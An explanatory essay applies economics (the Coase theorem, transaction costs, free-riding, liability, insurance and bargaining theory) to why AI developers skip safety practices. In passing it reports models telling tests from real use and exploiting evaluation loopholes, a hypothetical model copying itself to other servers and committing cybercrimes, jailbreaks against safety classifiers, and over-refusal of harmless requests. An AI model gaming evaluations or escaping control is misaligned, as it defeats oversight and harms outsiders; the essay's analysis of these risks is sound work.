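# Why beneficial safety practices go unadopted: costs that exceed benefits, or failures to bargain, coordinate and learn

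## What has to be explained when a beneficial practice is missing

A safety practice is a step that an AI developer can repeat from one model to the next to make its systems less likely to cause harm. Developers can, for example, let outsiders test a model before its release, mark machine-written text so that others can recognise it, or slow development while safety research catches up. Companies do not adopt every practice that experts recommend, and there are two broad explanations. The efficiency explanation is that a missing practice costs more than it is worth. The other is that the practice is worth its cost, but the companies that would gain can't reach an agreement, none of them will go first, or nobody knows well enough what works.

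Third-party auditing is a good first example. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts about 50 practices that might be expected of companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that these companies should have third parties audit their models. Respondents who worked at the companies supported the list as a whole more strongly than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. The sample was hand-picked, and the employees answered for themselves, not for their employers. Still, these results make it hard to argue that nobody in the industry had heard of third-party audits.

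Three years later, uptake was uneven. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reported that outsiders had tested their flagship models before release. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had commissioned no such testing. The institute found no public account of any for Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, or France's Mistral. It also looked for a stricter practice, in which independent experts check a company's own safety evaluations and the conclusions it draws from them, but found no mention of it at any of the nine.

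The four companies with no public account of outside testing are the same four that did not answer the institute's survey, so they may have done outside testing they did not disclose. The same doubt applies to the research firm SemiAnalysis's larger count of 857 models released by nine Chinese companies. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. The companies could have run tests privately, so the lack of published results is much weaker evidence about whether they test than about whether they publish.

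Practices also come in different strengths. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its internal models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them access to resources such as source code, training data and conversations with its researchers. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from one of the four, Apollo Research, on grounds of security or intellectual property, and that OpenAI picks the staff Apollo can interview. OpenAI has therefore adopted a weaker version of outside assessment and so far declined a stronger one. The two versions have different costs and benefits, so any explanation has to specify which one is missing.

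### Beneficial to whom?

The 98% figure comes from a survey that asked respondents to rate what companies should do, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, without mentioning any cost. It therefore does not show that outside testing is worth having at any price. It also does not show who would gain from the testing.

Suppose an outside tester finds a dangerous flaw before release. The developer avoids a lawsuit and an embarrassing recall, which is a private benefit. Its rivals may gain as well, since an accident at one company can turn customers and legislators against all of them. The joint benefit is the total gain to all developers, including the one that paid for the test. The social benefit also includes gains to everyone else, above all the people the flaw would have hurt. The private benefit of a practice can easily be smaller than its cost even when the social benefit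 is larger.

The gap between these sums comes from externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who have no part in the decision. Cato Institute's *Economists and Accountants* describes them as bypassing the market. A developer deciding whether to pay for a test has no financial reason to count the harm the test spares strangers, unless a court, a regulator or a customer makes the developer count it.

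Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Most safety practices fail this test without compensation, because the developer pays for them and others benefit. They may pass if some of those who benefit compensate the developer. Efficiency is a looser standard that depends only on total costs and benefits. Friedman's *The Swedes Get It Right* describes an efficient system as one that produces goods worth more than they cost and does not produce goods worth less.

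Costs also need to be divided into production costs and transaction costs. Production costs are the staff, computing, delay and slight loss of product performance involved in carrying out the practice. Transaction costs are those of finding partners, reaching an agreement with them, and verifying and enforcing it. The textbook *No Free Lunch* uses house-building as an example. Someone who builds a single house will probably hire a carpenter, a plumber and an electrician under separate contracts. A construction firm with steady work is more likely to employ them, which saves it from finding and negotiating with contractors for every job. The carpentry is a production cost under both arrangements, while the searching and negotiating are transaction costs. In outside testing, the production costs include the engineers' time and the weeks of delay, and the transaction costs include settling confidentiality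 terms, arguing over who may publish what, and checking that rivals do the same.

### The Coase theorem

The idea that connects these terms comes from the economist Ronald Coase's work on radio, as *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) recounts. In a 1959 article, Coase argued that if broadcasters owned their frequencies, they could resolve interference by trading. The journal's editor, Aaron Director, thought this was a mistake because a business that does not have to pay for the harm it causes will cause too much of it. He asked Coase to cut the passage. Coase refused, and defended it one evening at Director's house before a group of Chicago economists. One of them, George Stigler, later described a vote that began at twenty to one against Coase and ended at twenty-one to none in his favour. Nobody actually voted, but Coase agreed that the story captured the spirit of the evening.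 Director then urged him to write up the argument in a more general form, which became *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960).

An extract from that article on the website Teaching American History includes its best-known case, in which cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy his crops. In an example with invented numbers, the cattle would destroy crops worth 100, and a fence costs 50. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, he builds the fence because it costs less than the crops. If the law gives the farmer no claim, the farmer pays for the fence for the same reason. The fence is built under either rule, and the law only determines who pays for it. If the fence costs 150 instead, it is built under neither rule, which is the right result because it costs more than the crops it would save. Someone who saw only the damaged crops might well conclude that a beneficial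 practice was missing.

Medema states the Coase theorem in two parts. The first is that if people are rational and transacting costs nothing, they will reach an efficient use of resources however the law first distributes the rights. The second is that this use will be the same whoever starts with the rights, which requires stronger assumptions, roughly that people's valuations do not shift with their wealth. Only the first part matters for missing safety practices.

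The theorem gives a way to sort explanations for a missing practice. If the practice is worth more than it costs to everyone concerned, then one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. Reaching a deal may be expensive, the law may leave it unclear who has a right to what, or the parties may be mistaken about their own interests. If none of that is true, the practice was not worth its cost.

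Coase did not believe that private parties negotiate every inefficiency away. The Coase theorem does imply this in what the Cato Institute calls its extreme form, which leaves no problem of social cost. Medema describes the frictionless bargain as a useful fiction that Coase set up so he could move on to the real world, where markets, firms and governments all cost something to run. Critics have also called the theorem a "tautology", a charge that applies to any efficiency explanation that counts every obstacle as a cost.

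### Three developers and one practice

A small example shows how the explanations differ. Three developers are each deciding whether to adopt a practice, such as outside testing. Adopting costs a developer *c* = 10. It brings that developer a benefit of *b* = 4 and each of its two rivals a benefit of *e* = 4, because one company's accident would damage them all. When *k* of its rivals adopt, a developer's net benefit is *b* + *ke* − *c* if it also adopts and *ke* if it doesn't.

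| Developers that adopt | Each adopter gets | Each abstainer gets | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | – | 6 |

A developer that adopts alone loses 6. If all three adopt, each gains 2, for a joint surplus of 6, so moving from the top row of the table to the bottom row would be a Pareto improvement among developers. Yet each would gain 8 if it abstained while the other two adopted. Whatever its rivals do, a developer is 6 worse off adopting than abstaining. To reach the bottom row, the developers need an agreement that all three will keep, because goodwill won't be enough.

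Let *T* be the total cost of negotiating the agreement and checking that everyone keeps to it. If *T* is 9, it exceeds the surplus of 6 and there is no deal. If *T* is 3, the developers sign and have 3 left over, or 1 each if they split it evenly. The practice has the same benefits and production cost in both cases. An observer who sees only that nobody tests cannot tell whether the agreement costs too much or the practice is worthless.

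If the production cost *c* rises to 14, each developer loses 2 even when all three adopt, because each receives only 12 in benefits. No agreement among the developers can help, however easy it is to reach. But if each adopter also gives the public a benefit of 5, every adoption produces 17 in benefits for a cost of 14, and the practice is socially worthwhile. Whether its costs exceed its benefits therefore depends on whether we count only the developers or everyone.

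In Coase's world without transaction costs, the public would solve this by paying the developers to adopt the practice. The public gains 15 if all three adopt and the developers lose 6, so any payment between 6 and 15 leaves everyone better off. But the public is many millions of people, most of whom have never heard of the practice, and getting them all to contribute would also involve an enormous transaction cost.

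### The rival explanations

The practice may not be worth its cost. If the production cost is 18, each adoption yields only 17, even counting the benefit to the public, so the world is better off without it. The only appropriate remedy is to look for a cheaper way to do the same job. If the cost is 14, the practice is worthwhile overall but not for the developers, so something has to bring the public's benefit of 5 into their calculation, such as a subsidy, liability for harm or a legal requirement.

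The case where *T* is 9 is a failed bargain. The developers would gain from acting together but can't reach an agreement. Anything that makes it easier to agree would help, such as a standard contract, a trusted body that brings the parties together, or a quick way to verify compliance. Funding more research into whether testing works wouldn't help them, because they already know that it does.

A small change to the example shows how developers can end up waiting for their rivals. Suppose that 7 of the original 10 is business lost by releasing later than the competition, and that this loss disappears if both rivals delay too. Once the other two adopt, adopting costs the third developer only 3 and brings it 4, so it gains by joining and needs no contract to keep it from leaving. But the first to adopt still faces the full cost of 10, so all three may wait, even though each would adopt if the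 others did. A common starting date might be enough to get them all to adopt.

Missing knowledge is a different problem, because people may have the numbers wrong. If the benefit to each rival is 4 but the developers think it is 2, adoption by all three looks like a loss of 2 each, and nobody opens negotiations. Conversely, if the experts believe the benefit is 4 and it is actually 2, they are recommending a practice that leaves the developers worse off. Both errors are plausible for outside testing. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported many open questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic has itself argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.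 The remedy for missing knowledge is to run trials and publish the results. A legal requirement imposed too early could lock in a test that does not work.

More than one of these explanations can hold at once, and the remedies have their own costs. In the first version of the example, the joint surplus is 6 and an agreement costs 9. If a regulator could secure adoption at a cost of 5, the developers and the regulator together would gain 1. If it would cost the regulator 8, and the public gains nothing further from the practice, it is better to leave the practice unadopted, even though all three developers would have welcomed it.

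## Practices that cost more than they are worth

People who recommend a safety practice can overlook some of its costs and overestimate its benefits. In the example of the three developers, each adoption cost 10 and produced 17 in benefits, including the public's share. Suppose the advocates overlooked another 4 in costs, and the practice delivers only two-thirds of the expected benefit. Each adoption then costs 14 and produces about 11 in benefits, so the developers who ignored the advice were right to do so.

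It is easy to underestimate both the costs and the benefits of testing an AI model. The testers' fees and the engineers' time are obvious costs, but the weeks in which a finished model earns nothing, the attention of senior staff, and the harmless requests that a more cautious model refuses are less obvious. Product teams and customers bear these less obvious costs, and they seldom write the recommendations. The benefits are even harder to count, because nobody can point to the accident that a test prevented.

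Researchers have made this kind of cost-benefit comparison in two other fields, and in both, the people who ignored expert advice seemed fairly sensible.

### Home energy retrofits

Engineers routinely project that insulating a house or replacing its furnace will pay for itself in lower bills, yet many households don't do it. Economists call this the efficiency gap. The popular explanations are that households lack information or credit, that landlords would pay for work that benefits their tenants, or that people are short-sighted. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) tested another possibility, that retrofits save less than engineers predict.

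They studied the Weatherization Assistance Program, a US federal scheme that improves the homes of low-income families free of charge. An auditor visits the house and enters its details into software that predicts the savings from each measure. The programme pays only for measures predicted to save at least as much as they cost. The average household in the study received work worth about $5,150.

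The researchers couldn't bar eligible families from a federal programme, so they randomised encouragement instead. They randomly picked about a quarter of 34,161 Michigan households that looked eligible. Canvassers visited and telephoned these households and helped them with the paperwork. Nobody contacted the rest. The campaign raised the share of homes that got a retrofit from about 1% to about 6%. Since chance alone decided which households the canvassers approached, any difference in energy use between the two groups should come from the extra 5% of homes with retrofits. For example, if the encouraged group used 1% less energy on average, those homes must have saved about 20%.

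The estimated saving was in fact about 20%. It was worth some $233 a year per home, when the software had predicted $653. A retrofit cost $4,585 on average in these homes, and the savings over its lifetime came to between 31% and 76% of that, depending on how long the improvements last and how heavily one discounts future savings. The projections implied an annual return of about 12%. The actual return over 16 years was −2.3% for a household paying its own way. For society as a whole it was −7.8%, even after counting the reduction in pollution. (The social figure is lower because part of each family's saving is its share of the fixed cost of pipes and power lines, which other customers then have to cover.)

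Surveyors measured the temperature in 688 homes, about half of them retrofitted, and found no significant difference between the two groups, which suggests that the families had not used their savings to keep their homes warmer. Fowlie and colleagues think the software's predicted savings were most likely too high, partly because it had overestimated the homes' gas use before the retrofits by more than 25%. They conclude that, at least for home retrofits, there may not be much of an efficiency gap to explain.

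The main objections come from the Department of Energy, which funds the programme and replied to an early version of the study in *Getting It Right* (2015). It complained that the researchers had counted safety repairs, such as removing asbestos, as a cost of saving energy. It also said that the Michigan homes had unusually low energy bills and that the study covered an atypical period, when stimulus money had expanded the programme many times over. With health and safety included, it put total benefits at about four times the costs.

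Even without the repairs, the retrofits cost more than they saved. The department's own estimate of the cost excluding repairs was $3,894. The early version of the study put lifetime savings at $2,949, and the department thought rising energy prices would add about 10%, for a total of roughly $3,240. The objection that the homes were unusual is also weaker than it seems, because the department's national evaluation found savings of $223 a year in the same period, almost the same as in Michigan. That evaluation put the benefits of the energy measures at just under their cost. For the years before the stimulus, it found benefits of 1.4 times the cost, so retrofits may well be worth their cost under more normal conditions.

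Much of the remaining disagreement is about health. Nearly $5,000 per home of the claimed benefit is for avoided deaths. Fowlie and colleagues traced that figure to a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. They see little reason to believe the figure, given how little indoor temperatures changed.

Steven Nadel, executive director of the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, objected instead that the experiment, which included more than 30,000 households, had data on only 436 homes with retrofits. That does make the estimate less precise. But the researchers also compared families within a partly overlapping group of 7,304 applicants, without randomisation, and found even smaller savings of 8% to 10%.

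*Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021), a study in Illinois, attributed up to 41% of the shortfall to bias in the engineering models and 43% to differences in workmanship. Better workmanship might have made some retrofits pay, but it could not have delivered savings that existed only because the models were biased.

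Low returns can't fully explain the low take-up in the Michigan trial, though. The families paid nothing, so even the disappointing savings would have been a gain to them, yet about 94% of the encouraged households did not get a retrofit. The application was probably part of the reason. Families had to produce utility bills, proof of earnings, the deeds to the house and a social security card for everyone in the household, and then sometimes wait more than a year. The canvassing cost over $1,000 for each additional retrofit. These are mostly transaction costs.

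### Security advice that users ignore

Computer users are also known for turning down what is good for them, as when they choose weak passwords and click past warnings. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users, though often called lazy, are rational to reject most security advice, because following it burdens them more than the attacks do.

In Herley's test, an attack costs each victim *H*, and a piece of advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*. The advice is worth Δ*p* × *H* to the average user, who should follow it only if the effort costs less than that. He complained that security experts usually stop once they have shown that Δ*p* is above zero, which is true of almost any advice.

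Herley applied the test to phishing, in which criminals set up a fake copy of, say, a bank's website to collect passwords. The standard advice was to inspect web addresses carefully. Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year and assumed that each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, which averages 2.22 minutes a year across all users. If checking addresses takes a minute a day, each user spends 365 minutes a year on it, 164 times as long as the clean-up time it could prevent. With time valued at twice the minimum wage, the daily checks would cost the 180 million American adults online $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for victims' clean-up time. Direct losses were about $60 million, or 33 cents per user, and banks generally refunded them.

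Other advice was little better. A typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so using a different password for each account would nearly quadruple the number to remember. It would also give no protection against software that records keystrokes. Herley found no evidence that a browser's warning about a website's security certificate had ever saved a user from harm.

The 0.37% and the $60 million came from earlier research, but Herley assumed the 10 hours and the minute a day. His result can hold even if those assumptions are far off. A user who spent two seconds a day on web addresses would still spend 12 minutes a year to avoid a loss of 2.22 minutes.

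A more serious objection is that Herley measured the harm that remained while some people were already taking precautions. If everyone stopped, phishing might become more profitable and losses might grow, so the advice could be worth more than the existing losses. Herley also admitted that nobody knew how often most attacks succeed. That is a good reason to doubt the experts' confidence, and an equally good reason to doubt that users have correctly judged the advice to be useless.

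Herley's rule is also much harder to apply to the disasters that worry AI safety researchers. Herley warned against judging advice by the worst case instead of the average one, which is reasonable for phishing because it is common enough to count. There is no record from which to work out an average for a disaster that has never happened, so the value of preventing it depends on a guess about its probability. A practice that cuts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster by a tenth is worth $100 million a year if that chance is one in a thousand, but only $100,000 a year if it is one in a million.

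### What AI safeguards cost

Some costs of AI safety are easier to measure. Anthropic has published detailed figures for the classifiers it built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers are separate programs that monitor a conversation and block harmful content. These are mainly meant to defeat jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

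The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of conversations in a random sample of 5,000, or about 19 of them. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who developed the next version, acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the extra computing and refusals made the first version less practical to deploy.

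They reduced the computing required in stages. The first version examined questions and answers separately, which attackers exploited by asking the model to disguise its answers in code words. A classifier that read both together was harder to fool but needed about 50% more computing. The team then added a lighter classifier to screen all the traffic and pass only about a tenth of it to the larger one. Finally, they replaced the lighter classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on internal activity that the model produces anyway.

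| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Live traffic refused or flagged | Serious breaches per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 0.38% | 1.9 |
| Question and answer together | about 150 | – | 0.9 |
| Two stages | about 28 | – | 0.9 |
| Two stages with probe | under 4 | 0.05% | 0.5 |

A serious breach means an attack that got more than five of eight test questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found 13 such breaches in the first version and 2, 5 and 1 in the later ones. The differences between the last three rows could be luck because the counts are so small, but the fall in cost is much clearer.

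Anthropic estimates that the final version would add roughly 1% to computing costs if the company applied it to the traffic of one model, Claude Opus 4. The 23.7% figure for the first version also depends on assuming an efficient set-up. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% on live traffic, but in a "shadow" deployment, in which the classifiers run alongside the model without affecting users. All the figures come from a company assessing its own product. Even so, a cost that might well have put off a developer at the start of 2025 had nearly disappeared a year later, so anyone who explains a missing practice by its cost needs a recent figure.

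Figures for other costs are much harder to find. One figure for staff time comes from the same project, where testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final version, roughly one person's working year. That is little for a large AI company, but it covers only the testing of a single safeguard and excludes the time of the researchers who built it.

Security and delay probably cost far more than testers' wages, though public estimates are mostly guesswork. Protecting a model from theft by a foreign intelligence service could mean limiting which researchers can work with it, which would slow research. If a company expects a new model to bring in $5 billion a year, each week of delay costs it nearly $100 million. Much of this may be a cost only to the company, because if customers buy a rival's model in the meantime, the rival gains what the company loses.

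### What the safeguards achieve

Evidence about benefits is thinner. The breach rates come from tests, which don't show how many real attackers the classifiers have stopped or whether those attackers could have done any damage. The tests also don't cover everything a determined attacker might do. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, for the two-stage version without the probe.

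The same difficulty affects AI safety more widely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data. It also reports that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. By its count, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Evidence on the frameworks' long-term effectiveness is bound to be limited after so little time.

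A company can reasonably hesitate to pay for a benefit that nobody has demonstrated, but a lack of evidence for a benefit is not evidence that the benefit is small. Fowlie and colleagues had six years of utility bills to compare with the projections, so they could conclude that retrofits fell short. Most AI safety practices have no comparable data on their benefits.

### Would developers fix unsafe models anyway?

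Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, offered a version of the efficiency explanation in September 2026, after leaders of rival companies had called for a coordinated slowdown. According to the French technology site Clubic, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour themselves, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product and a company that neglects safety will fall behind. He also distinguished refusing to sell faster cars until they are safe from giving up on building better cars.

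If he is right, developers will adopt worthwhile practices without prompting, and the ones they leave out are probably not worth having. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, since users will soon abandon a coding assistant that deletes their files.

Zuckerberg's argument is much less plausible when the buyer and the victim are different people. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a poisoning won't be put off by a missing filter, and other customers will mostly notice the filter when it blocks their requests by mistake. The harm falls on outsiders, who can't respond by refusing to buy. The argument also depends on customers knowing which products are dangerous. Car buyers can look up crash-test results, but buyers of AI models often have no published safety results to check.

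Some AI safety researchers start from a similar view of companies' incentives but conclude, more pessimistically, that companies will adopt only cheap, convenient measures. They suspect that public discussion obscures this because employees don't want to make their company look reckless by admitting how little delay it would tolerate, and outside critics worry that saying so would lower expectations.

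This is a prediction, and nobody has measured how much companies would be willing to pay. It also doesn't show whether the more expensive measures are worth their cost. In the three-developer example, a developer acting alone would reject any practice that cost more than the 4 it gains, even if the cost was well below the 17 that each adoption is worth to everyone combined.

### Cheap practices that are still missing

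High costs can't explain why developers skip practices that take little money or time. If a company has already tested a model for safety, publishing a summary takes little more than the time to write it. Yet SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for fewer than 4% of the Chinese models it counted. Any company that tested one of the other models had already done most of the work needed to publish results.

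Defenders of the efficiency explanation can argue that publishing has hidden costs, since a bad result might embarrass the company, help an attacker or turn up in a lawsuit. They may be right, and the experience of the Michigan families suggests that paperwork can put people off even something free. But the retrofit trial and Herley's arithmetic were persuasive because the researchers put figures on the costs and benefits that others had got wrong. Without such figures, anyone can claim a hidden cost to explain why a company hasn't adopted a practice. The lack of adoption doesn't prove that the cost exists, since field trials have found firms passing up practices that would have made them money.

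## Bargains that fail although the parties would gain

The people with the most to gain from safer AI have no practical way to pay for it. Suppose a practice costs the developers $60 million and is worth $1 each to 150 million people. An organiser asks each of them for 50 cents, which would raise $75 million if they all paid.

If the appeal succeeds, each person gets a dollar's worth of safety whether or not they contributed. Paying 50 cents therefore makes financial sense only if it has at least an even chance of deciding whether the appeal reaches $60 million. Among 150 million people, that chance is practically zero. So people keep their money, the appeal fails, and they are all worse off than if everyone had paid. Economists call this free-riding. Some people would give out of generosity, but the developers can't count on that to cover the cost.

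Free-riding is less of a problem in small groups, because each member's share of the benefit is larger and the others notice who hasn't contributed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of American car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles withstand crashes. Drivers benefit too, but three insurers with 80% of the market can coordinate more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers.

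The people whom AI might harm have no equivalent of the insurers to act for them, and some have never used the product that may hurt them. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace to its source. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that adds nothing to the developer's cost of making the product.

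### Liability in place of a bargain

Courts can partly substitute for the missing bargain by requiring developers to pay for the harm they cause. In the three-developer example with a production cost of 14, each adoption spares the public a loss of 5. If a developer that doesn't adopt has to pay that 5 in damages, adopting is worth 5 more to it. When all three adopt, each then gains 3 instead of losing 2.

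But the developers would still need an agreement among themselves. A developer that adopts the practice spends 14, gains 4 from it and saves 5 in damages, so it is 5 better off not adopting, whatever its rivals do. Its adoption also brings the other two developers a benefit of 8, but it receives none of that. Liability to the public has therefore made the practice worthwhile for the developers as a group, but not for any one of them acting alone.

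In theory, liability can produce the right amount of safety. Under the ideal conditions Trout describes, where everyone is rational and well informed and the courts work as intended, a developer would add precautions until the next one cost as much as the harm it would prevent. Real courts fall far short of this ideal. Bengio and colleagues point out that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, especially when companies don't fully disclose how they manage risks. It may also be unclear whether responsibility lies with the developer, the company that built an application on its model, the business that deployed it, or the user. The growing use of AI agents, which act with less human oversight, adds to the uncertainty.

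Liability should matter much more in accidents that hurt outsiders than in those that hurt customers. Customers can already refuse to buy a dangerous product, so Trout expects liability to add relatively little in their case, and finds the research on its effects there mixed. One of Trout's examples of harm to outsiders is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer has bought that model yet, so the fear of losing sales gives its developer little reason to be careful.

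### Firms that cannot pay for a catastrophe

Even a perfect court cannot collect more than a company has. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and its model could cause a disaster costing $100 billion. A precaution costing $50 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent an average of $100 million of harm a year, so it is worth having. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so the precaution is worth only $20 million a year to its owners, and they turn it down.

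Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. According to Trout, studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that companies behave this way. The economist T. Randolph Beard identified an opposing effect. If a company is likely to go bankrupt, money it spends on safety would otherwise have gone to its victims, so the precaution costs its owners less than it appears. This matters little for very unlikely disasters, because the company will probably survive and its owners will have paid for the precaution out of their own profits.

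Insurance could restore the incentive. If the law required cover for the full $100 billion, and the insurer could see whether the developer had taken the precaution, taking it should lower the premium by about $100 million a year. The developer would then be willing to spend $50 million on it. The law has to require the cover because no company wants to buy insurance against losses it would never have to pay. But people take less care once somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by leaving the customer to bear part of each loss, inspecting what the customer does, and refusing cover to those who ignore safety rules.

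Insurers mostly do not sell the cover that AI catastrophes would require. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had much less cover in October 2025. Carrier Management (2025) relayed a newspaper report that the company had secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one source said the figure was much lower. All the sources agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI might have to pay in lawsuits already under way. By then OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), and it and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims.

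An insurer can survive one customer's large loss, but not thousands of losses at once. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, told a newspaper that the industry could not afford a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", Asianet Newsable reported. AI carries this risk because, as Bengio and colleagues note, hospitals, banks and schools increasingly depend on the same few models, so one fault could affect them all. Insurers also have little reliable data for setting prices, as EconoFact points out.

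OpenAI also considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can set aside money for claims, but it is a poor substitute for an outside insurer that would lose its own money if the developer were careless. Trout would ban pure captives and require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then have a financial reason to check on the others, because it would pay part of the cost of their accidents.

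Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main reason the largest AI companies take too little care, despite having argued earlier that it was. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could have survived a $20 billion bill. Many start-ups could not have, though OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed by raising more money. Trout also thinks that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for market share matters more to them.

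That is a guess about two people, and Trout chose $20 billion because it is what insurers might cover, not because it is what a catastrophe would cost. A disaster costing $1 trillion would have exceeded the net assets of every company on the list. Being able to pay for a moderate accident is no incentive to prevent a much larger one. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.)

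### Why a few well-informed companies might not agree

Developers are in a much better position to bargain than the public because there are only a few of them, they know what they want, and they can afford lawyers. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) addresses a similar puzzle about why states sometimes go to war even though war destroys things they could have divided between them.

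Suppose two states both claim a territory worth 100. The stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average the stronger state would get 50 from the war and the weaker 30. Any settlement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting. Fearon argued that rational leaders can fail to reach such a settlement for essentially two reasons: they have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or they can't commit to keeping the agreement.

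Private information can prevent a settlement. Suppose the stronger state believes it has an 80% chance of winning, while the weaker state puts the stronger's chance at 50%. The stronger now expects 70 from war and won't settle for less, but the weaker expects 40 and won't give up more than 60. They could tell each other about their armies, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

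A promise can be worthless even when both sides have the same information. A rising power may promise to respect today's border for ever, but in ten years it will be strong enough to demand more and nobody will be able to stop it, so its neighbour may prefer to fight now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to states competing to build superintelligent AI and concludes that a state about to fall behind might attack first.

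Companies negotiating over safety practices could face both problems on a smaller scale. Only the developer really knows what three more weeks of testing would cost it, and if others will compensate it for the delay, it has reason to overstate that cost. Developers may also have reason to break their promises. In the first version of the three-developer example, each developer does best by secretly dropping out while the others continue (a prisoner's dilemma), so a signed agreement is worth little unless they can check each other's compliance.

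A company may also hold out, refusing a worthwhile agreement in order to get a larger share of the gain. The three developers have a joint surplus of 6 to divide, but no two of them would gain by adopting without the third, so each can demand extra for joining. If each insists on 3, the demands add up to 9 and the deal fails.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Private information can prevent deals even between two parties who always keep their promises. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller with a single object and one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only a range of possible values for the other party and how likely each value is. The ranges overlap, so it isn't certain that a trade would be worthwhile. The object could also be a service. For example, a developer might pay a rival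 to let outsiders test the rival's model, to avoid being caught up in a scandal.

Ideally, a bargaining procedure would meet three conditions:

- Neither party can gain by misreporting their value when the other is honest (incentive compatibility).
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever their value (individual rationality).
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and not otherwise (ex post efficiency).

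Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can meet all three without money from outside. Adding rounds of negotiation or devising cleverer rules doesn't change this, because every bargaining game has an equivalent procedure in which both parties report their true values to a neutral broker and get the same result. This equivalence, which economists call the revelation principle, let Myerson and Satterthwaite cover every possible bargaining game by studying only procedures in which the parties report honestly.

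A simple scheme shows why outside money is needed. Buyers and sellers misstate what an object is worth to them because their claims affect the price they get. A broker could remove this incentive by charging the buyer whatever the seller says the object is worth, and paying the seller whatever the buyer says it is worth. Neither could then gain by lying. But if the object is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $60. Someone else has to supply the other $20, which is the entire gain from the trade.

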